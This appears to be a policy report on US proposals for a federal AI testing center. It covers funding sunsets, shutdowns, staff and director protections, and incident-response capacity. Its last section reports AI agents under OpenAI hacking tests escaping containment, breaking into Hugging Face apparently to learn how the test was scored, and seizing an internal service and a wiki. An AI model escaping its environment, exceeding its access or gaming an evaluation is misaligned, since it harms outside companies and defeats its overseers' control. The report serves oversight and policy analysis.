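The center could stay open without its statute after January 2032, as it has before, and Congress could keep funding it. But it would lose its power to hire experts on special terms, its guaranteed place in White House discussions, its legal duty to evaluate models and the special protection for companies' information. Other parts of public records law protect trade secrets, so the companies' files would not automatically become public. Still, a developer deciding in late 2031 whether to share an unreleased model would have a new reason to hesitate.

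The timing also limits how well the bill would preserve continuity between administrations. A law signed in January 2027 would be in force when a new president took office in January 2029, but it would expire a year before the January 2033 inauguration.

### Three other proposals

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February with one more senator from each party. The bill would also establish the center at NIST and assign it to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, presents the bill mostly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. The bill would create shared testing facilities with the national laboratories, offer prizes for AI research and open government datasets to developers.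 Its emphasis is closer to what Kratsios wanted from the center than to what Obernolte wanted.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had planned a larger bill than H.R. 9363. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft from June, covered research, education, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier AI. They split it up because, according to Saxena, a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

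The draft would have given the center far more resources. It authorized $100 million a year for three years, and appropriated money would have remained available until spent. The center could also have charged large developers and licensed evaluators fees, up to the cost of its work, and spent them without waiting for an appropriation. The draft set no cap on specially paid experts and deleted the cap of 15 in NIST's existing hiring law, which H.R. 9363 repeats. Obernolte offered an amendment in committee to restore the $100 million. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew the amendment. Vedomosti's account in November again mentioned $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, so the higher figure may return in a combined bill.

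The draft's section on the center would have expired three years after enactment. If Congress had enacted it on January 2, 2027, the center's authorized funding would have ended in September 2029 and its legal authority in January 2030. For about three months, the center would have had legal authority without authorized appropriations, the reverse of the gap in H.R. 9363, though it could have operated on fees.

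Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the draft's rules for developers into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside evaluators. It would also provide for incident reports and emergency orders, and restrict state laws on the same subjects.

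Most of the daily work would fall to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Critics complain, correctly, that the bill creates this official in a definition and provides no office, authorized funding or special hiring power. The definition, item 21, adds only that the Secretary shall appoint the person, and no section sets a deadline for the appointment. The bill's one source of money is a fee on large developers, which may cover only the cost of registering them.

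The new official would nevertheless face five deadlines within 180 days of enactment. Three are for regulations on developers' risk plans, the licensing of outside evaluators, and which changes to a model or plan trigger new duties. The other two are for confidential reporting systems. The regulations would have to go through the usual public notice and comment. If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, all five would be due by July 1, though the official might have taken office only in May, with a borrowed staff.

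| | H.R. 9363, committee text | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body or official | Center in NIST | Center under the Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Fees | None | Up to the full cost of the center's work | Registration costs only |
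| Specially paid experts | Up to 15 | No cap | No provision |
| Power to make rules for developers | None | Fees, by regulation | Yes |
| End date | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | None |

Congress could fill these gaps before passing the FRONTIER Act, and the Commerce Department could lend the Under Secretary staff from elsewhere. The sponsors are already revising the bill. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of the changes, which is known mainly for its treatment of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unavailable ten days later.

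The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 would also work poorly together. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the testing center. If both became law, the Commerce Department would have an Under Secretary who could regulate but had no testers, because the testers would work in a separate center with no regulatory power. H.R. 9363 would limit the Under Secretary's use of the center's results, since it bars any government from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activity. Unless Congress wrote an exception, the department might have to build a second testing team.

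### The case for sunsets and flexibility

Sponsors have reasons for leaving so much open. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know how much money the center needed. If nobody can estimate next year's budget, a statute that fixed staff numbers and test methods for decades would probably get them wrong, and might require the center to keep running tests that no longer detected anything. An end date obliges Congress to examine whether the center is still useful and whether its duties still fit the technology.

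A sunset can also win votes, because members who distrust new federal agencies may accept one for five years. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favored a higher authorization but warned against setting it in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Since the center now has no statute, a temporary one may be better than a permanent one that fails to pass.

The drawback of a sunset clause is that the center ends if Congress does nothing, whereas a permanent center continues until a majority votes to abolish it. Supporters need a majority to renew the center by a fixed date, whatever else Congress is doing that month. A busy or divided Congress can therefore let the center lapse even if most members support it.

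A law can stay flexible without risking a lapse. The FRONTIER Act has no end date, but the Under Secretary would have to review the rules for risk plans every year and the thresholds for covered developers at least every two years. If a review were late, the existing rules would remain in force. This seems a better design for a body meant to be always available, although an agency reviewing its own rules is less likely than Congress to ask whether the agency should exist.

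### An office that lost its money: technology assessment

Two older American cases show how a statutory program can lapse. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its committees expert advice on technical questions. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office eventually had a budget of about $22 million a year and produced some 750 studies, on subjects including missile defense, health care and the reliability of lie detectors.

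Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics considered the Office of Technology Assessment slow and thought other bodies could do its work. Congress stopped funding its operations, and it closed on September 29, 1995. The office still exists in law, though it has no staff, because its statute had no end date and Congress did not repeal it.

Committees could still use the finished studies, but they could no longer commission new ones from the office. Its staff dispersed, along with the network of outside specialists who had advised on each study and reviewed the drafts. Other congressional agencies still answered technical questions, but none immediately took over the long assessments. Congress asked its audit office to try one in 2002, seven years after the closure, and the audit office set up a larger science and technology team only in 2019.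 That year House appropriators also proposed $6 million to reopen the old office. Supporters needed only an appropriation because the office's statute was still in force, but Congress did not provide the money.

The technology office's closure is a warning about every bill that relies on annual appropriations, including H.R. 9363. The risk is greatest under the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary could have binding duties and no budget from the first day. The Great American AI Act draft offered some protection, because its center could have survived on fees. The comparison is limited, though, because the technology office belonged to Congress, and members could close it to show they were cutting their own budget. A center in the Commerce Department might have a president or a cabinet secretary to defend it.

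### A program that lost its authority: chemical security

The federal program to protect chemical plants from terrorists failed in the opposite way. It covered about 3,200 sites that held dangerous chemicals, such as chlorine or ingredients for explosives. Operators had to report what they held, write security plans and carry them out. CISA inspected the sites and checked people with access against the government's terrorist watch list.

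Congress had always given the program temporary authority and had renewed it several times. The last extension ran until July 27, 2023. Two days earlier, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it again. The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if no member objected, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The authority expired, and two years later Congress had still not restored it.

CISA still had chemical security specialists, but they could no longer require anything of the plants. CISA stopped its compulsory inspections, which had run at about 160 a month and had usually found a security gap more than a third of the time. It also stopped checking names, which had been arriving at about 300 a day. Companies no longer had to report new holdings of dangerous chemicals, so the government's list of high-risk sites began to go out of date. Operators could keep their guards and fences, and CISA offered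 them advice that they were free to refuse.

If the center's statute expired in the same way under H.R. 9363, less would stop immediately, because the center would have no compulsory powers to lose. Its testers could continue under voluntary agreements, as they do now. The Great American AI Act draft would have put more at risk, because its three-year limit covered the center's authority to license outside evaluators and to spend the fees it collected. After a lapse, developers' money could have been left in a Treasury account that the center could no longer use.

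## Rules that protect funding, staff and leadership

The chemical security program lost its legal authority while it still had specialists. An AI testing center that relies on yearly appropriations is more likely to run out of money than to lose its authority. Even steady funding will not keep the center working if officials can dismiss its testers or leave it without a director.

### How a yearly appropriation fails

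The federal fiscal year ends on September 30. If Congress has not passed a new spending bill or a temporary extension (a continuing resolution) by then, agencies that depend on annual funding must largely shut down. Funding is due to expire again on December 11, 2026, and another gap would be the third this year (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). By late November, the House had passed only three of the twelve spending bills for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate had passed none (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

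A continuing resolution keeps agencies open, generally at the previous year's rate. According to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026), it usually blocks new programs and funding increases unless Congress writes in an exception, and agencies may slow hiring while they wait. The AI center's budget could therefore stay flat for months even if H.R. 9363 became law.

Congress can also provide too little money or let the agency decide the amount. NIST planned to take its $10 million for AI in 2025 from its laboratories' base funding of about $857 million. A NIST director who needed money for another laboratory could shrink the AI budget with much less publicity than a cut in a spending bill.

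The president's officials may also withhold money that Congress has provided. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel an appropriation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to respond. Patty Murray and Rosa DeLauro, who are set to lead the appropriations committees in the new Congress, consider this illegal, and Akin expects them to insist on limits.

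### Who may work in a shutdown

The Antideficiency Act, a group of laws whose oldest part dates from 1870, forbids agencies to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. For more than a century, agencies did not think this required them to close during a funding gap. They cut back on travel and hiring but kept their staff working, and Congress usually approved the costs afterward. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, and the Attorney General each concluded in 1980 that most work had to stop. Letting employees work commits an agency to paying them, and the act generally bars them from volunteering instead.

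Some work may continue during a shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) calls work "exempt" if the agency can pay for it with other money that has not expired. Work is "excepted" if no money is available but the law allows it, most often because stopping would endanger life or property. To use this safety exception, the agency must find a reasonable connection between the work and safety, and a reasonable likelihood that delay would cause significant harm.

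A team responding to an AI system that was attacking hospital networks would surely qualify for the exception. A routine evaluation of a model due for release next month probably would not, because the exception leaves out regular functions whose suspension poses no imminent threat. Under guidance from the White House (2025), a function may also continue if other work that can lawfully continue depends on it. Testers might therefore keep working if the National Security Agency needed them for a project that still had funding.

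A law requiring an agency to keep a testing team available at all times would not by itself keep the testers at work, because ordering an agency to perform a function does not authorize it to work without money. Holland & Knight's *Government Shutdown Advisory* (2025) describes a memo in which the White House budget office went further and asserted that programs without funding "are no longer statutorily required to be carried out". On that view, the duty to keep the team available would be suspended on the day the money ran out.

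Congress can write an exception in advance that lets an agency make commitments before Congress has provided the money. One existing law lets the Army contract for a year's fuel this way. A similar clause could let testers work through a funding gap, although they might have to wait for their pay. Congress very rarely gives agencies this power.

### NIST in the shutdown of 2025

The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 42 full days. *Shutdown plans* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the Commerce Department's plan would have cut NIST's working staff from 3,426 to 1,183. Most research at NIST was to stop. But *What the government shutdown means for tech* (Axios, 2025) reported that the plan allowed "certain activities" of the AI center to continue if they had funding from outside the annual appropriations. It is unclear how much of the center's work this covered, or whether that work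 continued.

NIST also limited access to its buildings, equipment and computer systems, and the staff who manage its contracts were unavailable. Contractors could generally continue only if they already had funding and needed neither access nor active supervision. A tester with money for salaries might still have had nobody to approve a change to a cloud computing contract.

In mid-October the administration laid off staff at several Commerce agencies, including NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the firings. Axios did not report how many, if any, worked at the AI center. Specialists who are laid off may not come back even after Congress passes a spending bill and furloughs end.

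### Money that lasts longer than a year

Congress can make an appropriation available for two or more years, or until the agency spends it. Commerce's semiconductor offices could plan for normal operations in October 2025 because they had such funding from the CHIPS and Science Act. But the department had dismissed many of their staff, and many from the AI center, earlier that year, when there was no funding gap.

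Officials can also divert a reserve. When the appropriation for military pay lapsed in the 2025 shutdown, the Defense Department reportedly paid troops from multi-year research funds. The White House argued that the lapse made the research money available for payroll, an argument the Congressional Research Service describes as apparently new. An AI testing reserve would be too small to cover military pay, but its own department might want it for something more urgent.

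An advance appropriation is money that Congress approves in one year for use in a later one. Veterans' hospitals receive most of their funding this way, so a late spending bill does not close them. This protects only the accounts that Congress includes. In the 2013 shutdown the hospitals stayed open, but the Department of Veterans Affairs furloughed thousands of employees who handled benefit claims, because their salaries came from the yearly appropriation. An AI center would need advance money for its testers, its computing and its contract managers. Congress would also have to guess the center's computing needs more than a year ahead.

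### Fees from industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but it cannot normally spend this money until Congress appropriates it. In October 2025, during the government shutdown, it furloughed about 1,837 employees and kept about 828 working, according to Morgan Lewis' *What the Government Shutdown Means for the NRC and Its Licensees* (2025). Resident inspectors stayed at the power plants and the operations center kept taking emergency reports, while routine inspections, licensing and most rulemaking stopped.

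The NRC used unspent money from earlier years to keep some of this work going. Its monthly accounts show $10.5 million in new spending commitments in October, about 13 percent of the monthly average at its yearly rate of $944 million. It had about $26 million left in its general reserves at the end of the month. Staff who worked without this funding had to wait for their pay, as the commission's personnel chief explained in a letter to their creditors (Golder, 2025).

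Fees keep an agency open during a shutdown only if Congress lets the agency spend them without a new appropriation, or if the agency has saved enough from earlier years. The Department of Commerce (2025) expected its fee-funded patent office to stay open during the 2025 shutdown. But fees do not prevent officials from dismissing staff. That October, the administration tried to lay off staff at agencies including the patent office, until a court intervened.

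Fees only partly protect drug review. The Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and it used the money to hire reviewers and reach decisions sooner. In a shutdown it can keep reviewing with fees left from earlier years, but it cannot accept new applications that require a fee. Its authority to charge fees will also expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it again.

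Critics worry that a regulator will go easy on companies that pay its salaries. The danger is greater in AI than in most industries because few companies build the most advanced models. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget, the testers would have good reason to fear losing one. The drug agency also negotiates its review goals with industry before each fee renewal, which gives companies some influence over how the agency uses its time.

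A compulsory fee reduces the problem if a fixed formula sets the amount and a bad test result cannot lower it. Congress could also pay part of the cost from general taxes, so the center would survive the loss of a large developer. Some dependence would remain, but yearly appropriations also leave room for industry influence, because developers can lobby Congress to cut them.

### The consumer bureau's independent funding

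Congress went further when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs, up to a legal ceiling, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Because the bureau does not need a yearly appropriation, a government shutdown does not by itself close it.

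Independent funding did not keep staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) at work. In early 2025 the Trump administration halted the bureau's work and tried to lay off about 90 percent of its staff, according to *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a press release from the Oregon Attorney General, who is a party to one of the lawsuits. Courts stopped the layoffs, including a later plan to cut almost two-thirds of the workforce, Berry (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

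The administration then found a way to cut off the money. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was making a loss on this measure, so the office reasoned that the Fed had nothing to transfer. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, stopped asking for funds.

On December 30 Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading and ruled that "earnings" meant all revenue before expenses. According to Fortune (2025), she called it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. Vought requested $145 million for the next quarter under protest. A judge in California reached the same conclusion as Jackson in March 2026, and Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon did so in September, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*.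 Aiken also held that the director has a legal duty to request the money.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that "earnings" means profits and that the broader reading conflicts with the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress. The three rulings make this view unlikely to prevail soon, and the bureau has not appealed any of them.

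The transfer was vulnerable because it depended on a request from an official whom the president could choose. A law for an AI center could avoid this by requiring the transfer of a fixed sum on a fixed date, without any request. Congress could still reduce the sum, just as it cut the ceiling on the consumer bureau's funding by almost half in July 2025.

### A $20 million budget through a 40-day gap

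A simple example shows how much the details of funding matter. All of the following are assumptions:

- A testing body spends $20 million a year at an even rate, or about $54,800 a day. Of this, $12 million pays 60 employees.
- A funding gap lasts from October 1 to November 9. None of the body's work qualifies as an emergency, and Congress later gives staff their missed pay.
- A developer delivers a new model on October 6 and will release it on October 27, whether or not anyone has tested it.
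- Where companies pay fees, they pay a quarter of the yearly total on the first day of each quarter.

| Source of money | Available on October 1 | Full days of work during the gap | New model tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Two-year money, none saved from last year | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Two-year money, 10 percent saved | $2 million | 36 | Yes |
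| Fees that Congress must appropriate each year, none saved | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Fees the body may spend directly | $5 million | 40 | Yes |

Forty days of work cost about $2.2 million, so the body would have to save 11 percent of its two-year money to stay open for all 40 days. Saving that much would mean less testing during the rest of the year, and appropriators may treat the unspent money as a reason to cut the next budget. Congress could prevent such a cut by writing the reserve into the law. A closure would not save the government much, since staff paid from the yearly appropriation would eventually receive about $1.3 million for the 40 days they could not work.

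The fee-funded body does well only because the companies pay in advance. If they paid on the last day of each quarter and the body had already spent the September payment, it would have no money until December 31.

### Keeping skilled staff

Axios reported in February 2025 that NIST was preparing to fire all its probationary employees, which would gut the AI institute. New federal employees usually serve one or two years of probation, during which an agency can dismiss them fairly easily, and a young office has many such employees. Special pay and fast hiring powers, like those in H.R. 9363, can help it recruit experts but may not help it keep them if officials want them gone. Congress could shorten or waive probation for specialists, although *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the president's power to dismiss officials, has raised new doubts about job protections throughout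 the civil service.

The "tours of duty" that Kratsios favors would bring in people with recent experience at AI companies, but they would also guarantee regular departures. If ten testers each stayed for two years and each replacement took six months to recruit and clear for secret work, each post would be empty for six months in every 30, so two of the ten would be vacant on average. The center could avoid this by starting each search six months early. A tester who hopes to return to one of the companies under test would also have a conflict of interest, which would be harder to remove.

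A staffing floor is a legal minimum number of employees. For several years Congress required the Border Patrol to maintain at least 21,370 agents, but by 2017 the agency was almost 2,000 short because agents were leaving faster than it could replace them. The floor made the shortage easy to see but did not bring in more recruits. An AI center could easily have the same problem, because it would have to compete with much higher private salaries.

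A staffing minimum can also encourage an agency to hire whoever is available, since ten beginners satisfy a minimum of ten as well as ten experts do. Congress could instead require at least two people able to lead a biological evaluation and two able to lead a cyber evaluation, and have outsiders check their ability with a practice test. The minimum would also need its own funding, because the Antideficiency Act forbids an agency to hire people it cannot pay.

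### Directors after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A fixed term would have kept Collin Burns in his post only if the law had also limited the reasons for removing him. Congress used to have wide freedom to set such limits for members of independent commissions, but the Supreme Court took most of it away on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, the Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held 6–3 that the president could remove commissioners at will.

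The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency and suing in the government's name. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause.

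On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency could hardly match. Foretek (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* that two dismissed credit union regulators asked an appeals court for similar treatment in November.

The head of a testing center might have a better case for protection from dismissal. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, which would probably make the director an "inferior officer", someone who works under a presidential appointee. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect such officers. A center that tests models only by agreement also makes no rules for companies and brings no cases against them. But the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would write binding rules and almost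 certainly be removable at will. Congress may have to choose between giving an AI official regulatory power and protecting that official from dismissal.

Congress can also require the president to give notice and reasons before dismissing an official, but this helps only if presidents comply. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required.

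A succession rule may be more useful because it limits the damage from a dismissal. The law could make a senior career employee acting director as soon as the post became vacant, so the head of NIST would not have to fill in. It could also give the acting director full power to sign agreements and approve evaluations, and set a deadline for appointing a permanent director.

### Boards without a quorum

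A board of several members can keep working after one member is dismissed, but it may need a minimum number of members, or quorum, to make decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. It had a budget and staff throughout the period from January 2017 to March 2022, but it lacked a quorum because successive presidents and the Senate failed to fill the seats. Its administrative judges continued to issue initial decisions, but nobody could rule on appeals against those decisions, and about 3,800 cases accumulated.

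A dismissal can cause the same kind of lapse. When President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, only two members remained, one short of a quorum. The board could not decide cases for most of that year.

After *Slaughter*, Congress might still want quorum rules to influence commissions whose members it can no longer protect. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate could then stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. A quorum rule would therefore make a lapse more likely at an AI regulator. If Congress chose a board anyway, it could let members stay until their successors arrived and let staff finish evaluations the board had already approved.

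### Democratic control

Each of these protections makes it harder for elected officials to change policy. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that officials whom the president can remove "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Standard). People who think the government is too strict or too lenient with AI companies should be able to change its policy by voting. Funding outside the yearly process also removes a regular occasion for members of Congress to question how an agency spends its money.

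This objection applies most strongly to protecting people who decide whether a company may release a model, and less to protecting those who measure what the model can do. A president of either party needs to know whether a new system could help someone make a nerve agent, and voters gain no control over AI policy when an unrelated budget dispute stops testing. The law could give the testers secure funding and leave release decisions to officials whom the president can remove.

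Congress can also limit how long the protection lasts. If it funded the testing center for three years at a time, the money would outlast a shutdown, but members would have to vote on it again before the next presidential term ended.

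## Keeping incident response ready

Stable funding can keep testers working through a shutdown, and a succession rule can keep someone in charge of them, but responding to an emergency also requires people who can act within hours, often on a weekend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The two companies and the outside experts they hired or invited did almost all of the visible response work.

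### What a response requires

A response starts when someone detects the problem. The person on call has to recognize that it matters and alert the right people. Technical staff need access to the affected computers and models, and someone needs the authority to stop a test or shut down a system. The responders also have to warn others who may be at risk. Later, investigators who did not run the response should establish why the incident happened and whether the repairs address the cause.

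Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no plan ready for an incident of its own in May 2026, when a contractor exposed government passwords on a public website. A journalist had to alert the agency, and its staff worked out a plan as they went along, according to The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks*. CISA was already short of resources. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that former officials doubted it could still help banks and utilities prepare for AI-driven attacks.

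### Who responded in July

Hugging Face detected the break-in, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. The company's monitoring system uses language models to separate real alarms from daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys.

They then had to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. They gave the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI assessed the same month, and ran it on the company's own computers, where it did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. Because much of the break-in had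 taken place over a weekend, the company also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible and contacted the company only as a customer worried about its data. On Sunday, July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, according to OpenAI's published timeline. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among some saved files, called Hugging Face and connected the tests to the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with the family of models mainly responsible, though it found and stopped one more copy on July 29.

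OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 its on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to the same set of tests and advised that the tests could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and replaced it, and testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is now writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause or end the work. Those rules address the failure of June 27, when staff misjudged a valid warning.

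The government's visible role was small. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. A White House official said on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions a security firm, lawyers, outside researchers and the affected companies, but no government agency. Agencies may have helped in secret. The Commerce Department's testing center had people who could have understood the incident, since it published its joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability that same week.

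Other officials mostly asked questions afterward. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on July 31 and criticized OpenAI for apparently failing to detect the activity in real time. California's attorney general announced an investigation. On August 2, three weeks after the break-in began, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, and the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

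### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. The first visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI then asked them back twice, partly to give them a more complete set of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

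METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

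The larger weakness was the investigation's narrow scope. OpenAI limited it to June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the July 19 alarm. The investigators also did not examine how OpenAI responded or whether its planned repairs would work. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of why OpenAI kept the tests running after June 27. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, made much the same complaint to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

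METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether a developer's countermeasures address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The National Transportation Safety Board has a team assigned to investigate air crashes, but no American agency has one for AI, so the public depends on developers to invite outside investigators.

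### Reports without responders

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why these laws arguably did not cover the July break-in. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer may not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it.

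A California emergency services official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI itself then asked the state to strengthen its AI law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The deadlines also vary widely. California normally allows 15 days but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI has filed such a report about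 a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring. A European Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Even if reports arrive faster, someone still has to act on them. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and Arnold and Llerena warn that this information has little value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. Developers have no federal duty to report incidents involving models they use internally. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, recommend a standard reporting procedure and more capacity in federal and state agencies to receive, verify and assess the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25,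 2026, would require disclosure of significant incidents, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), which also argues that the information has value only if the government can assess it and respond.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises, though it would have missed any plans that governments keep secret.

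China's written guidance goes further. Its guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and set four levels of severity. Under them, companies should prepare before an emergency and assess their own performance afterward. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

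### What the proposals assume

The hotline, response unit and drills that Wasil and colleagues proposed depend on people being available at any hour. Staffing a phone line with one person for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for leave or training. Those employees also need specialists they can call.

Wasil and colleagues also propose that the government decide in advance which findings trigger an emergency plan and which department does what. Officials would regularly interview developers' employees, so some warnings could arrive before a company decided to report anything. In July, one OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, which an interviewer might have learned earlier.

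*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases its proposed regime on a "national security case", a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur write a cyberattack, proof that the model had given such help would be an incident even if the attack failed. The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their security.

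This definition avoids the main fault of the state laws because it requires a report even if nobody has been hurt. But the agency would need staff able to contain an incident, investigate a model and decide what other companies should change. Ortega's proposal is also limited to publicly deployed systems, while the July break-in came from an internal test and an unreleased model did most of the damage. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such documents for internal use too.

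In a November 2025 report, CNAS recommended creating a group for AI similar to the existing Cyber Response Group. In that group, senior officials from across the national security agencies meet regularly, even when there is no crisis. They can set up a second group to run the response to a major attack, as they did after the SolarWinds breach in 2020. CNAS also recommended joint exercises with companies, updated response manuals and a way to review incidents afterward. A group like this coordinates other agencies' responders, so it would be of little use if those agencies had none.

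Response plans also become outdated. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years. It released a draft update in late 2024, but CNAS found that the update was still not final in November 2025.

Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to an incident like July's. The president's main economic emergency law covers threats that originate wholly or substantially abroad. CISA can issue emergency directives that take effect within hours or days, but they bind only civilian federal agencies and the companies that run systems for them. The key parts of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry, had expired by November 2025. None of these powers would clearly have let an official order OpenAI to stop an internal test.

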